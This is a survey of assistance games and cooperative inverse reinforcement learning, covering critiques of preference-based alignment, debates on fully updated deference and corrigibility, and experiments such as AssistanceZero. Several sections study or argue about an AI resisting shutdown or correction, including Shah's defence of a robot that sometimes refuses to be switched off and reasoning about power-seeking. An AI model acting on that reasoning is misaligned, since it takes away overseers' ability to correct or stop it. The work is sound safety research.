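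Some people enjoy the suffering of others. If Alice's utility were a − 2b, the total would be 1.5a − b, and the machine would have a reason to harm Bob. Harsanyi wanted to leave sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum, and Russell thinks it reasonable for designers to put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales". This is an exception to the first principle, because the machine then ignores the human preferences its designers have excluded. Russell is less sure about excluding envy. An envious Alice has a utility such as a − e(b − a), which also falls as Bob's well-being rises. But envy and pride are so common, and perhaps so important for self-esteem, that removing them could have unexpected effects.

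A machine that weighs everyone's preferences equally has a different drawback, which Russell calls the Somalia problem. Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. He tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so no one would build it and it would help nobody.

Russell answers that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet in particular, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him. Society might compensate her when it wants his services for others. Robots would probably also coordinate so that they did not all go to Somalia at once, and then Robbie might not need to go. Russell offers these as possibilities without working them out.

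Loyalty alone is a poor solution, because giving Harriet's preferences enough weight to keep Robbie at home also affects how he treats Ivan. Suppose dinner is worth 1 to Harriet and an evening's work in Somalia is worth 100 to somebody there. Robbie stays only if he gives Harriet's preferences more than 100 times the weight of a stranger's. He will then also waste 100 minutes of Ivan's time to save her one. Compensation and coordination avoid this because they change how much Harriet loses or how much good Robbie does when he leaves, without changing the weights.

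### Preferences as the wrong target

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel asks what a machine should align with. He lists targets ranging from instructions to values, and distinguishes revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, from informed ones. He uses "values" to mean what the machine morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

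*Position* (2024), a survey of research on alignment between humans and AI, lists Gabriel's three objections to revealed preferences: people prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should behave, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances, so don't reliably show what they really want or deserve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. For example, someone may click on a link without benefiting from it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names Russell as a supporter of aligning machines with preferences, and objects that preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

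Russell answers part of this. For him, a preference is the informed choice a person would make after watching films of two whole lives, and behaviour is only evidence of it. A careless click or a losing move in Go therefore doesn't show what somebody prefers in this sense. The film test doesn't help with unethical preferences, which is why he needs Harsanyi's exclusions. It also doesn't help with preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances. A woman who has always heard that girls should not study may watch both films and sincerely choose the life without an education.

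Gabriel considers values the best target available, but sees two difficulties in specifying the principles and deciding who should choose them. Russell hoped to avoid both by having the machine learn from everyone without judging anyone. But he still has to decide which preferences to exclude and how to weigh people against each other, so he faces the same difficulties on a smaller scale.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preference satisfaction as the target even for a machine with a single user. They accept that learning a reward function can work for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. But they argue that a general assistant should meet standards for being a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. Such an assistant does not presume to know what its user wants, a point for which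 they cite the CIRL paper. It respects the user's values, leaves hard choices to her, and may refuse to harm others. It still learns her preferences, but uses them as information for doing its job.

They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people typically rate whether an answer is helpful or harmless. They are judging whether the answer meets a standard, and their ratings may not match what they want for themselves.

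A role of this kind deals with both of Russell's problem cases. Harriet's assistant doesn't delay Ivan, because good assistants don't do that, and it doesn't leave for Somalia, because it is her assistant. It doesn't need to weigh her time against his. Russell could reply that a machine can follow rules because they lead to better consequences, just as a chess program uses a catalogue of standard openings instead of working out its first moves from scratch.

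The two views disagree when following the rule leaves people less satisfied overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. With enough readers, a sum of preferences may favour them even after counting the authors' objections. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the copyright holders a veto. Whether that is better depends on whether many readers' small pleasures can together outweigh an author's claim, which moral philosophers have long disputed.

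### Values without a common scale

A further objection is that people may not have the kind of preferences that a machine could maximize. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. He may find neither option better. Yet the options don't seem equal, because then a slightly cheaper flat abroad ought to make him prefer emigrating, and it doesn't. A utility function cannot represent his preferences, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

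Spizzirri draws a stronger conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the utility function that the robot in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. Every member of Θ yields a reward function, so the robot can be unsure which utility function a person has but cannot learn that she has none. Spizzirri still considers Russell's approach a real improvement on ordinary IRL, because a machine that is uncertain about its objective accepts correction.

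This is right about the 2016 game but not about every later version. Benavoli and colleagues let the human answer that she cannot rank two options. Spizzirri argues that methods of this kind only postpone the difficulty. The machine must eventually do something, so it has to weigh the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, and asking about every decision does not scale. This argument is persuasive for a system that moderates millions of posts but weaker for the man who may emigrate, since he makes that decision perhaps once in his life and would want to make it himself. A machine could give him information and stay neutral, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, and Russell could agree, since wanting to decide for oneself is also a preference.

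Russell grants that "preference" is an idealization and that the details of how people want their lives to go are murky. He is mainly concerned with futures that nearly everyone would reject, such as human extinction. A machine can avoid those without ranking every pair of lives, and Berlin's influential but disputed view is consistent with this. The objection matters more for a machine meant to choose the best of many good futures.

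### What the game itself requires

CIRL requires both players to share a reward but does not specify what that reward measures. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions (2024)* observes that reward functions can accommodate any of the targets on Gabriel's list with minor changes, although some targets may require a reward that depends on the whole history. A designer could set the reward R to 1 whenever the robot carries out an instruction as the human meant it, and the theorem that reduces the game to a problem with one decision-maker would still hold. So several of the commitments in Russell's first principle are his own rather than consequences of the mathematics.

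| Commitment | Russell's principles | CIRL mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has no goals of its own | Yes | Yes, because the payoffs are identical |
| Instructions count only as evidence | Yes | Only if R does not itself reward obedience |
| Preferences outrank welfare and morality | Yes, except for sadism and the like | No, since θ can stand for any of them |
| A person's preferences stay the same | No | Yes, since nature draws θ once |
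| A single number ranks every outcome | Implied by "maximize" | Yes |
| The designer must weigh people against each other | Yes, starting from equal weights | No, since there is only one human |

The mathematics still suits some interpretations of θ better than others. Hadfield-Menell doubted that people observe their own θ if it stands for welfare. If a woman drinks her third coffee at ten at night, a robot that assumes she observes her θ will take this as evidence that late coffee is good for her.

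## 2015 to 2026: assistance games read as a plan for a machine that acts on human values by itself

If θ covers everything a person cares about and the robot can affect all of it, the robot has to learn about all of it to play the game well. Once it has learned enough, asking more questions only wastes time, and its best policy is to act on what it knows. It is then much like the machine at the ambitious end of Christiano's 2015 spectrum, which needs no further guidance.

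Much of what CIRL's proponents wrote supports this reading. The 2016 paper ended with the hope that machines would converge to the right purpose, Russell's film test covers whole lives, and Hadfield-Menell thought that a robot facing a very broad range of situations should reduce its uncertainty about a person's objectives in general. Spizzirri also discusses assistance games as a method of value alignment. None of them calls CIRL ambitious value learning, so the label is a reconstruction. Critics took this reading furthest, asking what a very capable machine would do once it had finished learning.

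### Staying on to find out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that a machine that defers to people only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it expects to learn nothing more from them. He added that a machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument with a machine that assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome does well under all three. The machine believes that people know which function is right and would do fairly well under it on their own.

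The machine begins to favour U₁ and acts on it. When its programmers walk towards the off switch, it rules out U₁, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50 percent each. The table lists its options with invented scores.

| What the machine does | Score if U₂ is right | Score if U₃ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switches to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
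| Finds the best compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shuts down and leaves things to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stays on, finds out which is right, then optimizes it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row, shutting down is the best choice. The machine optimizes better than people do, but people would be optimizing the right function, while the machine would be guessing which function is right. This holds only if the candidate functions differ enough. According to Arbital, if the only possibilities were paperclips and staples, a universe filled half with each would probably be better than anything people would do.

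More uncertainty makes shutdown look better compared with guessing. With *n* equally likely functions that have nothing in common, a guess is worth 100/*n* on average, so with a million candidates, shutdown beats guessing if people can achieve just over a millionth of what the machine could. But twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one candidate in a million, so the option in the last row loses very little value and beats shutdown whichever function is right.

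The argument holds even if none of the three functions is right. Suppose people's real values, V, are not on the list. The scores stay the same, because the machine calculates all of them from U₂ and U₃. The last row may be a disaster by V's standard, and shutdown much better, but the machine leaves V out of the sum because it gave V a probability of zero.

The blogger Scott Alexander turned this case into a dialogue in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). An AI is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. People trying to switch it off point out that if it goes ahead now, it will never be sure of the colour. So it asks for their favourite colour, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

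Designers might try to prevent this by giving the machine a prior under which it can't learn the right function by watching people. But the machine deferred to people only because it took their behaviour to follow the right function, so watching them would be informative. If people would instead do the same thing whichever function was right, and this was fairly good under every candidate function, the machine could probably find something even better under all of them, and would again have no reason to shut down.

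### What the robot does when it has stopped learning

Once the robot in the office-supplies game could learn nothing more, it acted on the average of the values of θ it still thought possible. A short calculation extends this to any CIRL game. If the probabilities P(θ) stay fixed from now on, the average over θ can go inside the sum:

Σ_θ P(θ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ) ]

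Here R̄ is the average reward function, Σ_θ P(θ) R(·; θ), and the calculation takes the human's behaviour as given. The right-hand side is the objective of an ordinary agent with the fixed reward R̄. If the robot has become certain of one value of θ, R̄ is the reward function for that value. Any uncertainty that remains no longer affects what the robot does. A robot that is 70 percent sure the woman wants coffee rather than tea, and can never learn more, behaves exactly like a robot built to value coffee at 0.7 and tea at 0.3.

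Before that point, uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour but doesn't always make it more deferential. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses an assistance game in which the robot learns the true reward function at some later time. Until then, its best policy trades off the average reward against power, which is roughly how well it could do across all the reward functions it thinks possible. The balance depends on how likely the robot is to learn the true reward function at each step. This tradeoff can make the robot careful. For example, it has a reason not to use up the last coffee beans before it knows whether anyone wants them. It can also make the robot hard to switch off, because once it is off it can't do well by any reward function.

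Arbital extends the argument to the prior. If the programmers notice that their prior will lead the machine to the wrong values, they will want to change it, but the machine has the same reason to resist as any machine has to resist a change of goal. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* wrote that CIRL gives "object-level corrigibility", since people can correct the robot's beliefs about its objective, but that they would also like to correct how it forms them. Carey's robot with the wrong sign in its reward function shows what can happen when people can't correct how the robot forms its beliefs.

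A better machine would have to believe that its conclusions about its goal will be wrong even after it has taken people's objections into account, and this belief is hard to spell out. Yudkowsky compared it to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts extremely well, has told him that whichever he chooses will be wrong. Arbital offers the comparison as a possible line of research, not as a solution.

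### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Alexander's article, published in October 2022, also relayed a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky and described two ways for alignment to succeed. The first is a sovereign, a machine so good that people never want to stop or redirect it. It treats commands as information about what people want, and it would let them destroy or reprogram it only if the best version of them really wanted to. The second is a corrigible machine, which may have the wrong goals but lets people correct it, so they can try again, perhaps thousands of times, until they have a sovereign.

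Russell thought the paperclip story rested on a misunderstanding of his proposal. An AI could be completely certain of such a bad utility function only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else people might want. He would start from a weak prior and let the machine converge gradually. While it still had something to learn, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

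Yudkowsky answered that the machine can stop exploring while it is still uncertain. It stops when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, and then it maximizes the average of the remaining possibilities. He believed that for any rule people currently know how to write down, this average would lie so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

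Russell also questioned whether it is a problem for the machine to stay on to learn. Its plan would be to do nothing and keep watching. By the off-switch theorem, it should propose that plan and let people veto it, unless it already knows what they will say. If watching is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell asked, "what's the issue?" Yudkowsky worried that the machine could foresee that it would one day act on all the evidence, and would protect its ability to do so.

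Russell and Yudkowsky agreed more than this suggests. Alexander had written that inverse reinforcement learning only moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to write the rules for inferring preferences and get them right the first time. Russell compared this to asking someone for the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress even though it doesn't produce the digits. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that working on one is progress towards a sovereign. But he saw no progress towards a machine that people can switch off, because a perfect rule would produce a perfect sovereign that still wouldn't let anyone shut it down, and an imperfect rule would produce a machine that wouldn't let anyone fix the rule.

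Russell also had an answer for imperfect rules. Suppose the prior excludes the true utility function U* but includes a function U′ that is 0.1 percent different, meaning that a machine maximizing U′ gives people at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had under U*. People would probably still be far better off than they could manage unaided.

This is true under Russell's definition, which measures the difference by the result. Alexander, however, had been talking about a machine whose utility function is 0.1 percent different from the human one, and a small difference between functions can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that people care about 1,000 things equally, and that the machine's function leaves one out, so the machine provides the other 999 in full and none of that one. If the values of the 1,000 things add up, people get 99.9 percent of the possible value.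 If they multiply, so that a life entirely without one of them is worthless, people get nothing. Yudkowsky's pessimism is justified only if human values are more like the product, or if the available rules are off by far more than one item in a thousand. Neither he nor Russell offered evidence on this in the exchange.

Alexander concluded that Yudkowsky and Russell disagreed mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence could correct. On shutdown itself, Yudkowsky has the stronger case. Russell's replies about priors and near misses give reasons to expect the machine's final estimate to be good, which supports trusting a sovereign more than it supports the claim that the machine will remain corrigible. One of Russell's doctoral students argued similarly, in a reply to the article, that an assistance game goes wrong when designers make a mistake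 in the prior or the update rule, which is exactly when people need the machine to listen to them. The student also reported an informal survey by another graduate student at Russell's research centre, in which two-thirds of respondents agreed more with Yudkowsky.

### Blaming the prior

In a post on an alignment forum, Ivan Vendrov argued that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. He changed Yudkowsky's example so that people's real values, V, are one of the three candidates. The machine still believes that shutdown would be worse than staying on. If that belief is correct, in his view, shutting down would be bad for people by their own values, and they should be glad that the machine refuses. If the belief is mistaken, the machine has made an error about the world, and more capable machines should make fewer such errors.

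The prior may still exclude V, and competition may favour machines that act effectively over machines with accurate beliefs. Vendrov thought both problems were serious, and he wasn't arguing that assistance games will work. He suggested that a prior wide enough to include V is easy to describe in the abstract, for example one that covers all computer programs and favours short ones. A commenter doubted even this, because a program for calculating utility needs some input, and it is unclear what the input should be or how a camera image could make one such program more probable than another.

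Another reply identified a gap in the argument that errors will disappear. What counts as an error depends partly on the prior and the human model, and if those are wrong, a machine can reason correctly from them and still reach the wrong values. Spizzirri makes a related objection, that the gap between "is" and "ought" also applies to the prior over utility functions. So Vendrov's argument explains the problem differently but doesn't make the designer's task much easier.

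Christiano explained why other researchers care about the difference. Many of them think it is very hard to find a procedure that would learn the right values even from unlimited data. They hope corrigibility will remove the need for such a procedure, because people could correct a machine that had learned the wrong values. Christiano took fully updated deference to show that uncertainty about utility cannot remove that need, because once the machine has absorbed all the evidence, the outcome depends entirely on whether the learning procedure was right.

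He had argued elsewhere that the procedure is hard to find even in what he called the easy version of the problem, where a machine knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The machine would still have to separate what the person wants from the person's mistakes, such as Lee Sedol's losing move, and behaviour alone doesn't show which is which.

Christiano reported that Russell had accepted in conversation that this may be hard in the limit. Russell hoped that cognitive science would keep up with AI, so that at each stage people would be happy for machines to optimize the best current guess about human values. Christiano found this plausible mostly as a brief stopgap, or if AI could automate much of cognitive science. He was also less worried than Yudkowsky that a machine would murder everyone. He thought realistic uncertainty about what people want was very unlikely to lead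 to that, because people so obviously don't want it.

He also thought that narrow value learning might work well enough for a machine to learn that people want to stay in control, in which case fully updated deference wouldn't be a big problem. But the machine would then be corrigible mainly because people want it to be, rather than because it is uncertain about the reward.

Christiano ended his comment by suggesting that a critic might do better to call CIRL a restatement of the alignment problem. On that view, CIRL could be a good way to explain the problem to AI researchers without talking about robots killing people, and it should be compared with other statements of the problem, not with methods for solving it. Christiano wasn't sure that Yudkowsky held this view. Vendrov agreed with it and said that having a precise mathematical object to point to had helped him in conversations with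 researchers.

### The toddler and the sovereign

Shah, who had called intent alignment a "generalization" of assistance games, made a similar comparison, describing assistance games as "math poetry about what we want" and coherent extrapolated volition as the same thing in English. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's informal proposal that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had become more the people they wish to be, as far as their wishes would then agree. The proposal specifies a goal but not how to build a machine that achieves it. Shah thought the same was true of assistance games, because designers don't know how to specify the set of possible rewards or the human model correctly.

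If designers could specify both, Shah would find it "totally fine" for an assistive robot to sometimes refuse to switch off. He compared the robot to the parents of a toddler who, in a fit of anger, wishes that they were dead. Parents who cared only about the toddler's good would not kill themselves, because that would be bad for the toddler.

Shah gave the same answer to the complaint that the robot ends up optimizing a fixed reward. People distrust fixed rewards because they expect to get them wrong. A "superintelligent CIRL sovereign", as he called it, would have billions of years to improve the universe, so it would have good reason to learn first. Devoting a thousand years out of a billion to a single question would take a millionth of the available time, which is worthwhile if the answer has more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of everything that follows.

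The calculation assumes that more study leads to the right answer, but a wrong human model can prevent that. Shah worried that assistance games might have very narrow safety margins, because a slightly wrong human model could lead to a slightly wrong reward function, which could be enough for a catastrophe. He wasn't sure, since there is a great deal of evidence that humans don't want to be murdered, and a human model would have to be quite odd to keep the machine from learning this.

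Someone who replied to Shah thought the danger was greatest if the robot learned only from how people pursue their goals. Almost nothing people do today makes a utopia or a dystopia more likely, so the robot would have to infer how they rank such futures from tiny differences in behaviour. Small changes to its model of humans could then reverse the ranking. Shah answered that people could tell the robot that one of these futures would be terrible. But he agreed that a robot that can't be switched off leaves less room for error. If that were the only problem, he would want a large part of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for something safer.

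The toddler analogy depends on the machine knowing better than people do. Shah had good reason to use it for a correctly specified machine, where this is true by assumption. With a real machine, people need some way to tell whether it knows better, and a machine with the wrong prior would be just as confident that it did.

### Making deference the goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a machine whose only goal is to be corrigible. He set out the idea in 2024 in *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target") and the essays that follow it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe the machine's overriding objective as empowering a particular person or group, the principal, to guide, correct and control it.

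A CIRL robot and a corrigible robot can act differently on the same errand. Alice sends her robot out for groceries, and a sale leaves it with spare money. It knows that she is sad today and that ice cream cheers her up. A CIRL robot that is confident she would be pleased buys the ice cream. In a discussion of the example, Harms agreed that a corrigible robot would not, since she didn't ask for it. Potham and Harms similarly judge that a robot told to throw away all the food in the pantry has failed if it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank, because it was optimizing for something other than its principal's power to correct it.

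Harms tried to define this power mathematically. In his example, Alice is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food nine times in ten, and otherwise orders one of the other two by mistake. Her power is the value of what she gets, minus the value she would expect if someone with random tastes gave the orders. The middle column below shows what a CIRL robot would maximize.

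| Alice's servants | Average value of her meal | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| Obey her, but bring the wrong food 30 percent of the time | 44.5 | about 31 |
| Bring exactly what she orders | 70 | about 57 |
| Ignore her orders, read her face and always bring her favourite | 80 | 0 |

The servants who read Alice's face are like a CIRL robot that has finished learning θ. They earn the highest reward in the table, but Alice has no power, because her meal would be the same whatever she ordered. Harms's objective requires the outcome to depend on what the human does, while CIRL's counts only how good the outcome is for her. CIRL gives weight to her actions only while they carry information about θ, whereas a machine that values her power still has a reason to obey her after it has learned θ.

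Harms's formula turned out to be badly wrong. It defines power as a difference, so a machine can increase power by lowering the subtracted term. In 2025 he reported that a machine following his definition would have a reason to ruin the world whenever people's orders matched their real values, which is most of the time. He withdrew the formula and kept it only as a warning, so CAST has no working mathematical definition comparable to CIRL's.

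In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi formalizes deference as a goal and proves that this version is corrigible in the off-switch game. His machine has five objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact, and the reward for its task. Like the ranking that Benavoli and colleagues proposed, this keeps the task and puts obedience above it. Harms thinks it is a mistake to give a machine any top-level goal besides deference, because that goal creates reasons to resist correction.

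A machine that only defers is no more moral than its principal. Harms accepts that such a machine would build a biological weapon on command, after repeatedly checking that the principal understood the consequences. Potham and Harms want principals to be certified, and they want technical limits that block certain harmful actions regardless of the principal's orders. Those limits are hard to reconcile with making corrigibility the machine's only goal.

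Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, instead questions whether developers could produce such a machine at all. Harms had hoped that a mostly corrigible machine would help them find and fix its remaining faults, so that each version would be closer to the target than the last. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Gillen doubted that attempting CAST would make a superintelligent machine behave better on a sufficiently early try. Two machines can behave almost alike and be very different inside, so the step from nearly corrigible to fully corrigible may require an entirely new design. Testing may not help much either, because developers can remove the signs of a fault without repairing it, just as a mechanic can adjust an engine until it stops making a strange noise. The mechanic would discover the remaining fault by driving the car, but discovering one by running a superintelligent machine could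 be fatal.

Gillen persuaded Harms on both points. Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, because a slight miss is more likely to be recoverable. But he told interviewer Wilbin in October 2025 that the plan was "extremely dangerous" and that it would be much wiser to slow down. Potham and Harms had outlined experiments to test whether corrigibility survives as language models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Harms said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time at the time of the interview.

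## 2018 to 2026: assistance games with a narrow reward parameter

In the assistance games researchers have solved, θ has stood for a recipe, a pie filling, the shape of a few blocks or the plan of a house. Nobody has built a machine that learns everything a person cares about. The solved games support the modest reading of CIRL, that it models a machine helping someone with a task. They also show how much depends on what the designer puts into Θ.

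### Recipes, pies and slot machines

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dhruv Malik and colleagues, presents a faster method for solving CIRL and tests it on a cooking game. A human and a robot make a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes, and θ is the recipe the human wants, such as a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The human can't tell the robot which recipe it is. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise.

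With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the older method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

In the solutions, the human sometimes signals which dish she wants by doing nothing. The robot starts with meat, which both dishes need. If the human wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she waits for a turn, because soup also needs bread and meat, so preparing either would leave the robot unsure. In these games, the optimal CIRL pair always made the right dish. When the robot used ordinary IRL and the human cooked as if she were alone, they failed up to half the time.

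How often the human and robot succeed together depends on whether the human teaches the robot. In Malik and colleagues' simulated cooking task, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the human taught, even if she sometimes made mistakes. The rate fell to about 70 percent when she cooked as if alone, and to about 40 percent when she also made mistakes. A pilot study found signs that real people teach, but the researchers called it very preliminary.

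Rohin Shah and nine colleagues also used kitchens, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Their robot has to bake a pie while the person who will eat it is busy elsewhere, and it doesn't know which filling she likes. It makes the dough, which every pie needs, and leaves the filling until it can ask her. In another example, the robot may find worms in an apple and have to put it in the trash or the compost. It asks which she prefers only if it finds worms. A system that learns a reward function first and acts afterwards can't postpone its questions like this.

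The kitchen examples assume that the human knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. Its human chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs she discovers only by trying them, like a gambler at a row of slot machines, and the robot helps her collect as much as possible. The robot must therefore track both her tastes and her beliefs about them. Chan later wrote that nobody in AI safety had really built on this work. He thought games of this kind were too hard to apply to large models. By 2022, developers had settled on the cruder method of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

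### A house the assistant cannot see

*AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and seven colleagues, including Russell, describes a much larger game. An assistant helps a human build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations that each hold one of ten types of block, counting air as a type. θ is the complete plan of the house, which only the human can see. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions. Both players receive a reward of 1 for an action that brings the grid closer to the plan and −1 for an action that takes it further away. The plans come from a dataset of houses, some of which the researchers kept back for testing.

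The assistant can help without knowing the whole plan. It can dig the foundation of a house while knowing little about the design, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant easily learned to build houses it could see but hardly learned to help with hidden ones. The shared reward depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about a hidden house was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that touching blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But they warned that training this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by doing the work itself and preventing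 the human from acting.

Their own algorithm separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The new network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- probabilities for the assistant's next action
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
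- a prediction of θ
- a prediction of what the human will do next

The search tries out an assistant action, draws a human action from the prediction, works out the next state, and scores the step by averaging over the possible plans:

R̂ = Σ_θ p(θ | history) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

After many such trials, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most often. Training then adjusts the network so that its action probabilities match the results of the search, and its predictions match what the human did and which house she was building.

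No computer can list 10^400 plans, so the network gives a probability for each type of block at each location, about 11,000 numbers in all. These probabilities are enough to score a step because the reward is a sum over locations. If a location is empty, and the plan has stone there with probability 0.7 and air with probability 0.3, placing stone has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whatever the rest of the house looks like.

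The method also needs a model of human behavior. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player's help, and compared eight models with the recordings. Models that choose nearly optimal actions predicted real players' actions badly and built too fast, completing at least 99 percent of a house in ten minutes, while real players completed 80 percent. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but completed just 41 percent. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which predicted actions almost as well and completed 75 percent.

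The table shows how the assistants did on unseen houses with an imitation-based human model.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, with the search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The researchers also built two assistants modelled on how developers train language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other received further training on the actions of an expert human assistant. When the builder was the human model that also plans, it needed 245 actions working alone. These two assistants saved it four or five actions, and AssistanceZero saved it about 65. The researchers did not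 test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge on its own, so the experiment doesn't show that assistance games beat that method.

In a study with people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant trained on expert actions, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert, in random order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the assistant trained on expert actions an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed participants. Once, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

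### One signal for each shape

Learning from corrections isn't guaranteed even when θ has only two values. In the game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

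Suppose the robot starts out 20 percent sure that the human wants the wide shape, and interprets her actions as if she were building alone. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape always does this, while someone who wants the tall shape does it half the time, because the order doesn't matter to her. So

P(wide | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it by adding a block at the side. She gets the tall shape either way, and this happens whenever the robot starts out less than one-third sure of the wide shape. Assuming that she is more rational does not help, since the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake.

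Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible, meaning that nothing the person does can redirect it in time. (Their game has no off switch.) They fix it by having the robot model a person who anticipates how such a literal-minded partner will respond. If she wants the tall shape, she does slightly better by placing her block on top, because her partner can then be certain which shape she wants. With a somewhat erratic partner, their formulas give the top a value of 1.76 to her and the side 1.32. If she wants the wide shape, the side is worth 0.68 and the top −0.24. Each placement therefore signals a different shape, and a robot that knows this can be certain of her goal after one block.

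They prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if every goal has its own signal and sending it loses no reward. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions available to each player. But the robot's certainty makes the effect of an incomplete Θ worse. If she wants a third shape that is missing from Θ and also starts with a block at the side, her first move convinces the robot that she wants the wide one.

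### A preference that changes every round

In all these games θ stays the same throughout. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let it change every round in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. The human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the reward.

| | 2016 game | 2026 game |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Nature draws it once | It may change every round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play |
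| Length of play under one θ | Many steps | One action by each player |
| Does the robot see the reward? | No | Yes |
| What the robot learns over time | The value of θ | How to respond to each of her actions |

If the woman in the kitchen wants coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, the assistant can't predict Tuesday's drink from Monday's. But it can learn to fetch the beans when she reaches for the grinder. Over many rounds, it learns how her actions signal what she wants that day, rather than which drink she generally prefers.

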